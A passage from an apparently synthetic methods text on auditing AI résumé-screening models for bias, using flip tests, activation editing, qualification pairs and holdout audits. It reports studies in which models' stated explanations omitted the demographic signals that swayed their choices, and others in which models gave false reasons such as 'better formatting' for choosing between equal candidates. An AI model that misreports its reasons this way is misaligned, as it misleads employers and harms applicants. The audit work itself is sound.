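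Counterfactual fairness also depends on a causal model that no data can fully check. Suppose that a quarter of the people in each group have career breaks. These people might have had breaks in either group. Or switching everyone's group might prevent their breaks and cause breaks for a different quarter. Both accounts fit the records, and both would still fit even if people could be assigned to groups at random. But if the first account is true, a screening model that penalises breaks is counterfactually fair, and if the second is true, half of all applicants would get a different score in the other group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures.

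### Removing the career break

An auditor needs fewer assumptions to test how a career break affects the score, because the break appears on the application and the auditor can remove it. In the running example, suppose the auditor removes the break from the applications of the 100 able people in group B who have one. The model then treats them like other able applicants and advances 80 of them instead of 10.

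| Change to group B's applications | Advanced from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 0.82 |
| Names swapped | 310 | 0.82 |
| Career breaks removed | 380 | 1.00 |

Group B's total now equals group A's. If the ten who advanced before still advance, there are 70 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and McNemar's χ² is 68.

Removing a career break from a real résumé also changes the applicant's apparent experience or age. Suppose an applicant left university 14 years ago and took two years off. The auditor can fill the gap by extending one of the jobs, which adds two years of experience, or close it by starting the career two years later, which makes the applicant look younger. Trying both is worthwhile because a model may respond to experience or age as well as to the break.

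We cannot tell from this arithmetic whether the model is wrong to count the break. If the past reviewers had been right and these 100 people could not do the job, removing the breaks would still raise the number advanced from 10 to 80, and the extra 70 would be bad hires.

*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports no known published research that establishes whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired. Most research on gaps looks at hiring and pay. All ten language models in the study leaned towards answering that people with gaps do perform as well, but a model could give that answer and still score a résumé lower for having a gap. An employer who thinks breaks matter for a particular job can usually test for the underlying concern, for example by checking whether a licence is current or setting a short exercise in the latest software.

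Once the auditor has decided which features the job justifies, they can limit the test to the other paths. Phenomenal World (2019) describes this approach, called path-specific effects, as measuring the effects of race that pass through other attributes and keeping only those on paths judged fair. In the hiring graph, an auditor who accepts schooling but not career breaks would change the group and the breaks together but leave schooling unchanged.

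### Whether group can change on its own

Every test so far assumes that an auditor can switch someone's group and choose what else to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination, because it treats race as something one could change while keeping the rest of the person the same.

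Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the objection for causal graphs. Using such a graph means assuming modularity, which is the idea that one can alter any arrow without altering the others. They ask what it would mean to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding fixed whether someone goes to Mass or believes in the resurrection. These are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of it. They argue that the pattern of men choosing maths and women choosing other subjects is likewise part of what sex means in a society. If so, sex is not a separate attribute that an auditor can change while holding department fixed.

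*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that giving two people identical files makes them equal in one respect but unequal in another. To a prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, having no previous arrests is unexpected for a Black defendant but unremarkable for a white one. Similarly, a recruiter reading two résumés with the same career break might assume that the woman took it for childcare and that the man was unemployed.

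In 2020, the Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The decision depended on whether his sexual orientation should stay the same when he was compared with a woman. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two comparisons. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers.

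Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a name swap only has to change a signal of race, not race itself. The swap gives the applicant a name they would plausibly have had if they were of another race. He compares this to listing a genuine painting as a forgery. If buyers offer less, the seller learns that authenticity affects the price, even though the painting is still genuine. On this view, a flip test can detect racial discrimination even if race is a social construct.

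This seems right for names, which have no bearing on the job. It helps less with schools and career breaks, because they can signal group membership, qualifications or both. Weinberger treats discrimination through indirect proxies as a harder problem than the one he is solving.

Mossé and colleagues offer another defense of causal tests, treating race as a summary of many more specific attributes, much as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. An auditor can change the race a résumé suggests by changing "Greg" to "Jamal" or "Harvard" to "Howard." If both changes have similar effects, it makes sense to speak of the effect of race. If they don't, the auditor has to decide how much weight to give each.

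The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not think empirical tests of discrimination are impossible. Weinberger, like Mossé and colleagues, accepts that values help decide which signals or attributes to vary. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor changed and what stayed the same, with a reason for each choice. A reader who thinks women with career breaks deserve the same treatment as men without them can then see whether the audit tested for that.

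### Names that also signal class and age

Swapping names to change the race they suggest can also change the social class they suggest. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) used five surveys with about 11,500 respondents in total to test the assumption that such names differ only in the race they suggest, and found that they also suggest class. If a model ranks Emily above Lakisha, the difference may be due to race, class or both.

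Choosing different names does not easily solve this. Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to identify a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers give it more often (such as Jalen or Nia) than if less educated Black mothers do (such as DaShawn or Tanisha). An auditor who avoids names associated with poverty may therefore end up with names that signal race weakly.

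Names go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest age too. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, points out that earlier researchers chose names from the birth records of a particular period without asking people how old they thought someone with that name was. The same name may have been even more popular in another decade. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, don't think the problem is serious and defend using such names, based on an audit with many aliases and detailed public records.

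To separate race from class, an auditor can include white and Black names from each end of the class range. If the model treats upper-class and lower-class white names as differently as it treats white and Black names, class could explain the racial gap. Whether to subtract the part of the gap due to class is again a matter of judgement. An applicant rejected because her name sounds both Black and poor loses the interview whether or not the auditor subtracts it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that assumptions about class are part of how people perceive race, so subtracting them removes some of the effect the auditor set out to measure.

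### Gaps that appear with realistic detail

The result of a flip test can also depend on details unrelated to the applicant. Karvonen and Marks gave language models more than 100 real résumés for information-technology jobs, with names and pronouns indicating a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts like those in earlier research, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

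They then added details an employer might include: the company's name, the location, and a description of its culture copied from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, prompt and instruction.

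The commercial models followed the same pattern. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white ones. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help. Karvonen and Marks describe the race gap as gone, though by their own figures GPT-4o still had one of nearly 4 points. When they added the instruction to be selective, the gaps were between about 5 and 8 points. (They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet here, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

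Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps, and found gaps of a similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details from Palantir and a job in Texas.

The longer prompts may have widened the race gaps partly by making the models stricter. With the short prompt, Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates, which left few close decisions that a name could change. With Meta's details, it accepted 40%, and its race gap rose from 2 points to nearly 12. Gemma-2 still accepted 80% with Meta's details, and its gap was only 2 points. Whether or not strictness explains the gaps, an employer should test a model with the prompt and acceptance rate it will use in practice.

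These models are now old, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. Gao and colleagues used real job postings and found gaps of at most about 3 points in favour of Black names. In their data, models that favoured Black names more also tended to favour women more. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names from five racial and ethnic groups and found little or no bias on average when models had a clear job description. In one of the exceptions, a model gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

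### What the stated reasons leave out

An employer may not catch this kind of bias by reading the explanations that models give for their decisions. Karvonen and Marks found no mentions of race or gender in the explanations from tests that had shown significant gaps, either by searching them or by having GPT-4o review them.

They also examined a test in which Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and again no explanation mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from military and government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in the military and government.

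Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and then there was no demographic reason to mention. But chance would not produce a 10-point gap in one direction, so at least some of the explanations left out something that affected the decision. A reviewer who saw only one version of each application would have had no reason to object to the explanations.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

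Karvonen and Marks also removed all names and pronouns and added one line to each résumé saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and the colleges in each city have roughly similar standing. With Meta's details in the prompt, this line alone produced race gaps averaging up to 7.6 points.

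To find out whether the models were responding to race, they edited the models' internal activity. The method, affine concept editing, starts with a separate set of artificial examples in which names or explicit statements indicate race and gender. At each layer of the model, the average activity for one group minus the average for the other gives a direction, which they rescale to a vector *u* of length 1. They also calculate *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model reads a real application, they change its activity *v* to

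*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This moves the activity to the midpoint along the race direction without changing anything at right angles to it. They do the same for gender, at every word and every layer.

The table gives the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates or the historically Black colleges.

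| Model | Names, short prompt | Names, Meta's details | Same, after edit | Colleges, Meta's details | Same, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

After the edit, all the average gaps were below 2.5 points. Unlike a probe's success, this is evidence that the models used the information. The decisions changed when Karvonen and Marks changed it, so the decisions must have depended on something along those directions. The directions came from examples about names and stated race, so if the models had favoured Howard only for its prestige or location, the edit should have made little difference to the college results.

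The directions may contain more than race and gender. Names also suggest class, so a direction calculated partly from names may include class. Karvonen and Marks also report no comparison with edits along random directions, so some of the effect could come from the disturbance that any edit causes.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black ones. After the edit it accepted 67% of both, so the edit raised both rates as well as closing the gap. Mistral Small's results are easier to interpret because the edit mainly lowered the higher rate. It had accepted 34% of white candidates and 46% of Black ones, and afterwards it accepted about 33% of each.

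The averages were below 2.5 points, but some individual gaps were larger. Under one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. Under another, it favoured the mostly white colleges by 4.5 points, whereas before the edit it had favoured the historically Black ones by 8.6. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot normally use it. The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a general-knowledge test, but nobody checked whether they chose people who would do the job better.

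The edit also would not remove every proxy. A model can penalise career breaks because past reviewers did, without representing anyone's race or gender. If the model in the running example works that way, editing those directions would leave the penalty in place.

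## Testing whether better qualifications win

A flip test can show that names don't affect a model's decisions, but not that qualifications do. A model that ranked applicants at random would favour no group on average, so it would pass. To find out whether a model responds to skill, an auditor needs applicants whose relative merit is already known. Employers' records rarely provide this, because past shortlisting decisions and ratings may be wrong. The auditor can instead write pairs of applications in which one candidate is better qualified.

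### Building pairs with a known order

Castleman and colleagues divide the qualifications in a job posting into required and preferred. A language model generates a base résumé with all the required qualifications and no others. It then generates weaker versions by removing *k* randomly chosen required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding *k* preferred ones, such as an understanding of internet protocols for a solutions engineer. The researchers give the model under test the posting and two of the résumés, in random order, and it outputs "first", "second" or "abstain". They prompt it to abstain if the candidates are equally qualified.

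Two axioms define the right answer. Let *R*(*c*) be the set of candidate *c*'s attributes that matter for the job.

- Strict preference: if *R*(*c*) ⊃ *R*(*c*′), meaning that *c* has every relevant attribute of *c*′ and at least one more, the model should choose *c*.
- Indifference: if *R*(*c*) = *R*(*c*′), the model should abstain.

Each axiom has its own measure:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate / all unequal pairs

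discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model abstains / all equal pairs

A model gets a perfect score on this test if it always prefers the résumé that meets more of the posting's requirements. The name "criterion validity" can mislead, because personnel psychologists use it for how well a score predicts later job performance, which this test doesn't measure.

An auditor needs the model's scores on both unequal and equal pairs. A model that always abstains scores 0% on unequal pairs and 100% on equal ones, while a model that always picks a candidate at random scores 50% on unequal pairs and 0% on equal ones.

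Castleman and colleagues took 186 postings for 25 job titles, mostly in technology companies, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. They built 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that contained errors.

### How often nine models chose the better candidate

In each range below, the lower figure is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher one for résumés that Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it abstained instead of choosing the weaker candidate.

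| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% |
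| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |

Most models did well when the candidates were three qualifications apart. When the candidates were only one qualification apart, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better one in 7–13% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

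Llama 3.3 70B looks no better than chance in the first column, but it was not guessing. Nearly all its errors were abstentions. The results for software engineers, averaged over the three sizes of difference, show how much this matters:

| | Chose the better candidate | Abstained | Chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% |

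Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same criterion validity, but the 8B model chose the weaker candidate seven times as often. When the models made a choice, the 70B model was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the 8B model.

Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining in high-stakes decisions, since a person can review the unclear cases. That is reasonable if the employer has someone to review them. If the employer's software breaks ties at random, half of the abstentions become wrong choices, and Llama 3.3 70B ends up choosing the better software engineer about 85% of the time.

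How often a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Castleman and colleagues reworded their prompt by hand without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineers fell from 96% to 69%, while its discriminant validity rose from 37% to 89%. The new wording apparently made Gemma more likely to call a tie, whether or not the candidates were equally qualified. Audit results for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with another.

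### When the candidates are equally qualified

For the equal pairs, Castleman and colleagues reworded a base résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different demographic signals. Some pairs signaled the group only through names typical of Black or white men or women. Others included an award or a role in a professional association that stated the group.

Most of the nine models abstained in fewer than 90% of these pairs. Some of their explanations correctly described the candidates as equally qualified but then gave a false reason for picking one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

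When a model picks one of two equally qualified candidates, it makes an error under the indifference axiom, and Castleman and colleagues call this over-assessment. The error isn't necessarily demographic, because the wording also differs between the candidates. To separate the effects of wording and group, an auditor can compare these pairs with reworded pairs from the same group, or check whether the choices favour one group. The over-assessment rates were as follows.

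| Candidate | Group signalled by name | Group stated in an award or role |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10% | 14% |
| White women | 11% | 22% |
| Black men | 11% | 24% |
| Black women | 12% | 25% |

Names made little difference, but stating a candidate's group made a larger one, which disadvantaged white men. Part of that gap may arise because the white men's résumés mentioned bodies such as the "European Men's Professional Association", which would look odd on a real résumé. A model might give an award from such a body less weight than one from an association of Black professionals, which is a familiar kind of organisation.

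Castleman and colleagues also ran a version in which the models had to choose a candidate, so an unbiased model should select each group about half the time. White men had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed. Forbidding ties can produce a false gap, as it did in *Beyond the Name*, but some of these preferences also appeared when the models could abstain. For nurse practitioners, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the woman in 31% of mixed-gender pairs and the man in 17%. It chose the Black candidate in 37% of mixed-race pairs and the white candidate in 14%.

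The results by race for software engineers are unreliable. Castleman and colleagues report that models allowed to abstain favoured Black candidates overall but white candidates for this job. However, for every model, their software engineer figures by race are identical to those by sex, which suggests a copying mistake.

Newer models declare ties more readily, at least when the text is identical; reworded copies are a harder test. Vohra and Ravikiran had their five models rank four applications at a time. The models always declared a tie when the applications differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and never when quality varied. But they also usually recognised the otherwise identical applications as a test of bias, so the ties may not show how they would treat two equally good applicants in practice.

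### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced all nine that Castleman and colleagues tested. *Can AI Judge You?* applied their method to four newer open-weight models in late 2026, using 14 jobs in India. Each job had a base résumé and 14 variants, with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added. The models judged each résumé on its own, 20 times, both by deciding whether to shortlist it and by scoring it from 0 to 100.

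The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which removing required qualifications lowered the shortlisting rate or the average score.

| Model | Shortlisting, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

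The scores nearly always fell when three requirements were missing, but the decisions often stayed the same. For a backend engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version every time. An employer relying on its yes-or-no answers could not have told which versions lacked the three requirements. The score test is easier to pass because any drop in the average counts as correct, however small.

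The models also compared résumés side by side. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, which stops this position effect from favouring either candidate on average but doesn't remove the errors it causes. An auditor should show each pair in both orders and count how often the model's choice changes.

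These results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 models' scores because the jobs and measures differ, but they show that a newer model can still overlook a missing requirement.

### How much each qualification counts

Ordered pairs show whether a qualification matters, but not how much. A factorial experiment estimates how much each attribute matters by testing every combination of attributes, so that each one varies independently of the rest. An attribute's weight is the average change in score when only that attribute changes.

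Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, ran this kind of test for Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 combinations from 0 to 10. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no history on the platform by 1.2, and the wrong skills by 0.7. A woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points compared with a European man's name.

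An average near zero can hide differences in how a model treats the same qualification in different groups. To look for these, Hoffmann and colleagues added interaction terms:

*score* = α + θ*g* + Σβₖ*x*ₖ + Σφₖ(*x*ₖ × *g*)

Here *g* is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group, and each *x*ₖ is 1 if the candidate falls short of the ideal profile in some respect. That shortfall has weight βₖ for the comparison group and βₖ + φₖ for the group of interest. θ is the gap between the groups when both candidates match the ideal.

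For Arabic men compared with European men, θ was −0.026. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 smaller for Arabic men, while the penalty for having no platform history was 0.068 larger. So, with everything else ideal:

| Profile | Arabic man's score minus European man's |
|---|---|
| Matches the project in every respect | −0.026 |
| Too little experience | +0.045 |
| No history on the platform | −0.094 |

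These gaps are tiny next to a penalty of 2.25 points, and an experiment this large can detect effects that would rarely change a decision. The gaps could matter more between closely matched candidates. When Gemini ranked three profiles at a time, demographic attributes had more weight relative to other attributes. In a second experiment, on web content writers, women's names lowered scores on average. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old.

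Wang and colleagues estimated similar weights from choices between two candidates who differed in both qualifications and stated group, so they could express group effects in terms of qualifications. For the 20 models that had completed the final stage of training, being a woman was worth about as much as one more year of education, and being Black about as much as eight more months. The models also gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalised all three groups more when a résumé had no work experience. In this design, résumés without work experience also lacked the evidence of those skills.

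*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 recent models by varying sex, race, age, citizenship and education in a short description of a candidate for operations manager. On a 0–100 scale, a degree added 2.13 points. Being Black added 1.14, about half the effect of a degree, and being a woman added 0.37. But the average rating was nearly 95, so few employers would have rejected anyone on these scores. The description also said that every candidate met all the essential requirements, so it is unclear whether a degree should have counted at all.

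### Where the order of merit comes from

All these tests depend on the auditor's judgement of what makes a candidate better. Castleman and colleagues base that judgement on the job posting, which lists what an employer asked for rather than what improves performance. If a posting requires a degree that the work doesn't need, a model that rewards the degree will still pass.

Some of the errors they count are also debatable. In one pair, the "better" candidate's summary had an extra sentence about technical curiosity and a passion for keeping up with trends. Six of the nine models abstained, and a recruiter might well have done the same, since anyone can claim to be curious. In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which was right if the other candidate's work history was enough, because the posting accepted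 "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree.

People don't always agree with the intended order either. In *Can AI Judge You?*, experts who compared pairs agreed with it in 79.6% of 186 judgements, even though the forms highlighted what had changed. Auditors should have people who know the job check the pairs, and drop any they disagree on.

Another limitation is that a real applicant rarely has all of another's qualifications plus more. If one has more experience and the other a more relevant degree, the axioms don't rank them. Even the artificial pairs don't always meet the condition. In one of Castleman and colleagues' published examples, the stronger product manager gains a computer science degree and experience with AI tools, but loses a business degree and a line about managing suppliers' budgets. Factorial weights show how a model makes such trade-offs, but judging whether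 it makes them well requires evidence about how people perform once hired.

Artificial résumés are also cleaner than real ones. Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with a small set of résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit. They first added any required qualifications that were missing, then made the stronger and weaker versions. Criterion validity fell by nine percentage points on average. GPT-5's fell from 94% to 87%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 72% to 43%. The order of the models stayed roughly the same, so artificial résumés may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will be wrong.

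Messy presentation may be part of the reason. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote 102 artificial résumés without changing the qualifications. They added padding, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI tool would, or scrambled the layout as file conversion can. The most accurate of the six small open models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs. But 29.6% of its comparisons had a different result after a rewrite. That figure probably overstates the problem for clearly unequal candidates, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and even a small change in score could break a tie.

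A qualification test can also miss a proxy that its résumés don't contain. Suppose the auditor in the running example pairs an able applicant who has no career break with someone who can't do the job. The model advances 80% of able applicants without a break and 10% of applicants who can't do the job. If the two decisions are independent, it advances only the able applicant in 72% of pairs and only the other in 2%. When it advances just one of the two, it picks the able applicant 97% of the time.

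Now suppose the stronger applicant has a career break. The model advances only that applicant in 9% of pairs and only the other in 9%, so when it advances just one of them, it does no better than chance at picking the stronger. A language model asked to write a résumé that meets every requirement is unlikely to include a career break unprompted, so the auditor has to add one to the stronger résumé and check whether the hiring model still prefers it.

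## Holdout audits against later job performance

A holdout audit checks a model's scores against later job performance, whereas paired résumés test whether its rankings match an auditor's judgment of who is better qualified. The auditor takes people whose data the builders never used, waits until they have been in the job for a while, and checks whether those with higher scores performed better and whether this holds equally for each group.

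### Building the holdout set

The quickest way to get a holdout set is to split old records in half. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) split 4,372 candidates for 183 roles, all interviewed by an AI system, then trained models on one half and tested them on the other. Adding the AI interviewer's report to the usual information about a candidate raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles.

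Dividing the records stops a model from doing well by memorising individuals. But unless the auditor also separates them by year and employer, both halves cover the same years and employers, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's applicants or a new client's.

A split by time is closer to real use. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues trained their models on 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 39,947 from January 2018 to April 2019. If an employer keeps retraining its model, the holdout period has to start after the last update. A vendor that sells one model to many employers should also test it on employers left out of the training data, because the model may have learned what particular managers reward.

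If an auditor splits applications at random, data from people who applied more than once can end up in both halves. At pymetrics, for example, applicants could use one set of game results for several applications. The auditor should therefore assign each person, rather than each application, to one half. If the split is by time, the auditor should drop anyone from the later period who also appears in the earlier one. Reporting how many people this removes is also useful, since repeat applicants may differ from the rest.

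Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down the outcome, the measurement date and the cutoff, such as "rated satisfactory or better after 12 months, with anyone dismissed for poor work counted as a failure". If dismissals weren't counted, the worst hires might disappear from the data before their first review. An auditor who tries five outcomes at four dates runs 20 tests, and on average one will be significant at the 5% level by luck.

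In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) registered three outcomes before following applicants for a year. They dropped one, promotion, because fewer than 2% of applicants had been promoted. They also added seniority, which they label as unregistered so that readers can discount it.

Group membership belongs in a separate file, linked to the scores by an ID number, so that the model has no access to it. Managers who rate the new hires shouldn't see the scores. If they do, a high score may lead them to give a high rating, which the model will then seem to have predicted.

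### Comparing predictions between groups

The simplest summary is the correlation between score *x* and performance *y*:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If the auditor in the running example could see everyone's ability and counted "advanced" and "able" as 1 and their opposites as 0, the correlation would be 0.71 in group A and 0.56 in group B.

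A lower correlation shows that predictions are worse for one group, but not whether they are too high or too low. For that, auditors use a regression test that the researcher Anne Cleary published in 1968 for college admissions tests:

*performance* = α + β × *score* + γ*g* + φ(*score* × *g*)

Here *g* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Group A's line has intercept α and slope β, while group B's has intercept α + γ and slope β + φ. If γ and φ are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance in either group. Otherwise there is differential prediction, and a single line for everyone will systematically mispredict performance in at least one group.

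Suppose scores and performance both run from 0 to 100, and that in group A expected performance is 20 + 0.6 × *score*.

| Expected performance | Score 40 | Score 60 | Score 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 44 | 56 | 68 |
| Group B, if γ = 5 and φ = 0 | 49 | 61 | 73 |
| Group B, if γ = 12 and φ = −0.2 | 48 | 56 | 64 |

With γ = 5 and φ = 0, members of group B perform better on the job than members of group A with the same score. An employer that applies one cutoff to everyone will reject some people from B who would have outperformed people it accepts from A. With γ = 12 and φ = −0.2, the two groups' lines cross at a score of 60. The model underrates members of B below that score and overrates them above it, so the direction of the error depends on where the employer sets its cutoff.

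In that last case, γ alone would be misleading, because it is the gap at a score of zero, which perhaps nobody has. Subtracting the cutoff from every score before running the regression makes γ the gap at the cutoff, where it affects decisions.

A negative γ needs particularly careful interpretation. If group B has lower average ability, a noisy score can produce a negative γ even when the model ignores group membership, just as the imperfect skill test produced a false gap earlier.

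### Employers see the performance only of people they hire

These audits require performance data, which employers don't have for the applicants they rejected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has long had the same problem, where it is called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect have a disease, they can misjudge the accuracy of the cheaper test they used first.

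If the employer in the running example hires everyone who advances and managers record performance fairly, the auditor sees that 320 of the 380 hires from A (84%) and 250 of the 310 from B (81%) do well. That gap could easily be chance. The regression can't relate the model's decision to performance, because every hire has the same "advance" decision. The difference between the groups is among the rejected applicants, whose job performance the employer never sees.

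| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | 620 | 690 |
| Of these, able to do the job | 80 (12.9%) | 150 (21.7%) |

Counting every rejected applicant as a failure would make the model in the example look as if it had never missed an able person. Li and colleagues decided against this method because it confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision, and they cite earlier work that found it tends to increase bias against racial minorities.

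When a model gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor can at least calculate a correlation among the hires, but it will usually be too low. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants. If the employer hires the top 20%, the correlation among those hires is only about 0.26, because their scores are all high and differ little. Psychologists call this range restriction, and the standard correction is

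*R* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among hires and *u* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. Here *u* is 2.14, and the formula turns 0.26 back into 0.5.

Range restriction can also create a false difference between groups. If the same cutoff admits the top half of group A and the top tenth of group B, a true correlation of 0.5 in both groups shrinks to 0.33 in A and 0.23 in B. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the model predicts worse for B. The slopes in Cleary's regression don't shrink this way as long as the employer hires on the score alone, which is a good reason to compare slopes instead of correlations.

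Few employers hire on the score alone, though. If managers also interview people and hire low scorers only after an outstanding interview, the low scorers they hire will be unusually good, and the slope will look flatter than it is. If managers demand a better interview from members of B than from members of A, the hires from B will perform better than their scores predict. γ will then be positive, and the auditor may blame the screening model for the interviewers' bias.

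### Estimating how rejected applicants would have done

Li and colleagues faced a version of this problem one stage earlier. They wanted to know how many of the applicants their models selected would have been hired, but recruiters had interviewed only about 5% of applicants. They tried three approaches.

The simplest comparison covered only people the recruiters had interviewed. Among them, the models' scores predicted who would be hired, but the recruiters' apparent preferences did not. This comparison is unfair to the recruiters if they had already weeded out the worst applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise calls it naive to measure group differences only among accepted people.

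Another approach is to let the interviewed applicants stand in for similar people whom nobody interviewed. If a recruiter had a chance *p* of interviewing someone with a particular background, each such person who got an interview counts as 1/*p* people. With *n* applicants picked by the model, the estimated hiring rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ(*y*/*p*)

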